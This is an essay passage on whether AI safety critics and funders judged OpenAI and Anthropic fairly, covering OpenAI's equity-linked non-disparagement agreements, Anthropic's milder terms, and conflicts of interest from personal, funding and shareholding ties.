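In the 2022 discussion about whether OpenAI got too much criticism, a commenter defended the extra scrutiny by comparing OpenAI to FTX. Some leading effective altruists had praised FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor. The cryptocurrency exchange then collapsed, leaving customers unable to withdraw billions of dollars, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. Many effective altruists were ashamed of having helped his reputation while knowing little about how he ran his business.

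By the same reasoning, if outsiders trusted OpenAI partly because people who cared about safety seemed to approve of it, those people should find out whether it deserved that trust.

The comparison with FTX is a sound warning against treating friendship and shared values as evidence of good conduct, even if OpenAI did nothing like what FTX did. But the two cases differ in important ways. FTX hid its fraud in accounts that its admirers could not see, whereas critics can check many of the complaints about OpenAI against published documents. The movement also had a reason not to look too closely at Bankman-Fried, because he was giving it money. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, was giving money to OpenAI and could have asked hard questions without risking its own income.

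### The agreements that kept former staff quiet

People who trusted OpenAI before May 2024 lacked important information. That month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For some, this was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring, believing he would lose his shares.

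The secrecy did extra damage because outsiders had been treating silence as good news. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company has serious safety problems. If it does, each researcher who leaves has a 50 percent chance of saying so publicly, and if it doesn't, nobody complains. After three researchers leave without complaint, the chance of serious problems falls to about 11 percent. But if all three signed agreements not to criticise the company, their silence isn't evidence either way, and the chance is still 50 percent. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreements will be far too confident that the company has no serious problems.

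A LessWrong user described making roughly this mistake. The user had expected OpenAI to have confidentiality agreements, but not to ban people from criticizing it and from even mentioning the ban, and concluded that their picture of the company had been "systematically too optimistic". The commenter who raised FTX in 2022 had already complained about non-disparagement agreements, but the threat to people's shares was not widely known until Vox reported it.

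#### OpenAI's response

Altman answered within a day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and had his signature on them. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but that would be a poor excuse from a chief executive whose board had fired him six months earlier for a lack of candour.

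OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless the promise was mutual. This fixed most of the practical problem, but it did not restore the lost information, because not all of the former staff who had kept quiet for years started talking.

One forum writer saw nothing obvious OpenAI could do to regain trust. The writer still wanted critics to tell the company what would make them willing to work with it again, because stopping dangerous AI would probably require its cooperation at some point. Stating those conditions is more useful than permanent hostility, which gives a company no reason to improve.

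The episode justified some extra suspicion of OpenAI, particularly of reassuring claims that only its staff could confirm. That suspicion should fade as former employees show that they can speak freely, and several have since criticised the company by name.

#### Other developers' agreements

Forum users asked almost immediately whether OpenAI's rivals had similar agreements. The LessWrong user who had been too optimistic about OpenAI expected to find similar ones at other companies, "especially Anthropic".

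Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though milder ones than OpenAI's. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had started removing the terms that June, after the news about OpenAI, and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal the terms.

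Even these milder terms could keep outsiders from hearing what former staff thought, and Anthropic removed them only after a rival got into trouble. A critic who thinks people once trusted OpenAI because they lacked information should think the same, to a lesser degree, about Anthropic.

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former executive who wrote a book criticizing the company. No agreements like OpenAI's have come to light at Google DeepMind or xAI, but this is only weak evidence that they had none, because nobody outside OpenAI knew the full terms of its agreements until they leaked.

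### The same ties to Anthropic

If close ties create a duty to check on a company, many critics and funders now have that duty toward Anthropic. Karnofsky works there, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found it. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in the company. Leike and others moved there from OpenAI, and 80,000 Hours recommended jobs there.

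Outsiders know less about these ties than they once did about the foundation's links with OpenAI. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees and removed most of its old disclosures. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, it did so partly to protect people's privacy, and it kept a few disclosures that helped to explain a grant. Privacy is a fair concern when people are married or share a house, but these relationships are also the most likely to affect someone's judgement.

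Several forum users think that the ties make people go easy on Anthropic. One wrote that Open Philanthropy could not be trusted on AI safety, partly because of its connections with the company, and that friendship was often a bigger conflict of interest than money. Another, relying partly on second-hand accounts, wrote that people who wanted grants could criticise OpenAI freely, because the foundation had no good relationship with it left to protect after the fight over Altman's dismissal. The same user wrote that criticising Anthropic was "slightly risky", especially for anyone who said that it was harming the world or should stop, though mixing praise and blame was fine.

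If that is accurate, it is the best explanation yet for a real difference in treatment. Open Philanthropy is by far the largest funder of AI safety work, so even a slight preference could affect what many people write. But the commenter also thought the foundation had become more reasonable about this and would mostly not overreact. Nobody in the discussion named a grantee who had lost funding for criticising Anthropic.

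Others offered more innocent explanations. One commenter, who was also disappointed with the foundation, thought its staff saw the risks differently. On this account, they believed that AI could turn out in many ways and that Anthropic might work out how to make it safe. Someone who believes that will be gentler with Anthropic, whether or not they have friends there. But friendship can also produce the belief, and outsiders can't easily tell which came first.

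According to the same discussion, METR mostly avoided Open Philanthropy funding to limit conflicts of interest. That makes its criticism of any developer more credible, although it still depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models.

The ties also aren't all to Anthropic. Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy while living with its director, served as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The theory that friendship makes people loyal to one company fits someone like him poorly. Friendship might instead make people in these circles too gentle with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and harder on Meta and xAI, where they know fewer people.

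Critics' writing about Anthropic only partly supports the charge that they were lenient. Hardly anyone complained when it broadened its marginal-risk clause in October 2024, and its short testing windows drew less criticism than OpenAI's. But many of the people with the closest ties to the company were furious when it dropped its pause commitment. Habryka had also compared Anthropic with FTX, writing that he was only slightly better at judging the character of Anthropic's leaders than he had been at judging that of FTX's. This suggests that the ties affect how closely critics examine Anthropic more than how they judge what they find.

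Since Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, critics and funders who hold its shares have had a more ordinary conflict of interest, because a successful campaign against the company could lower the value of those shares within hours. People who publish judgements about AI developers should disclose whether they own stock in one, as financial journalists generally have to, both when they criticise OpenAI and when they praise Anthropic.
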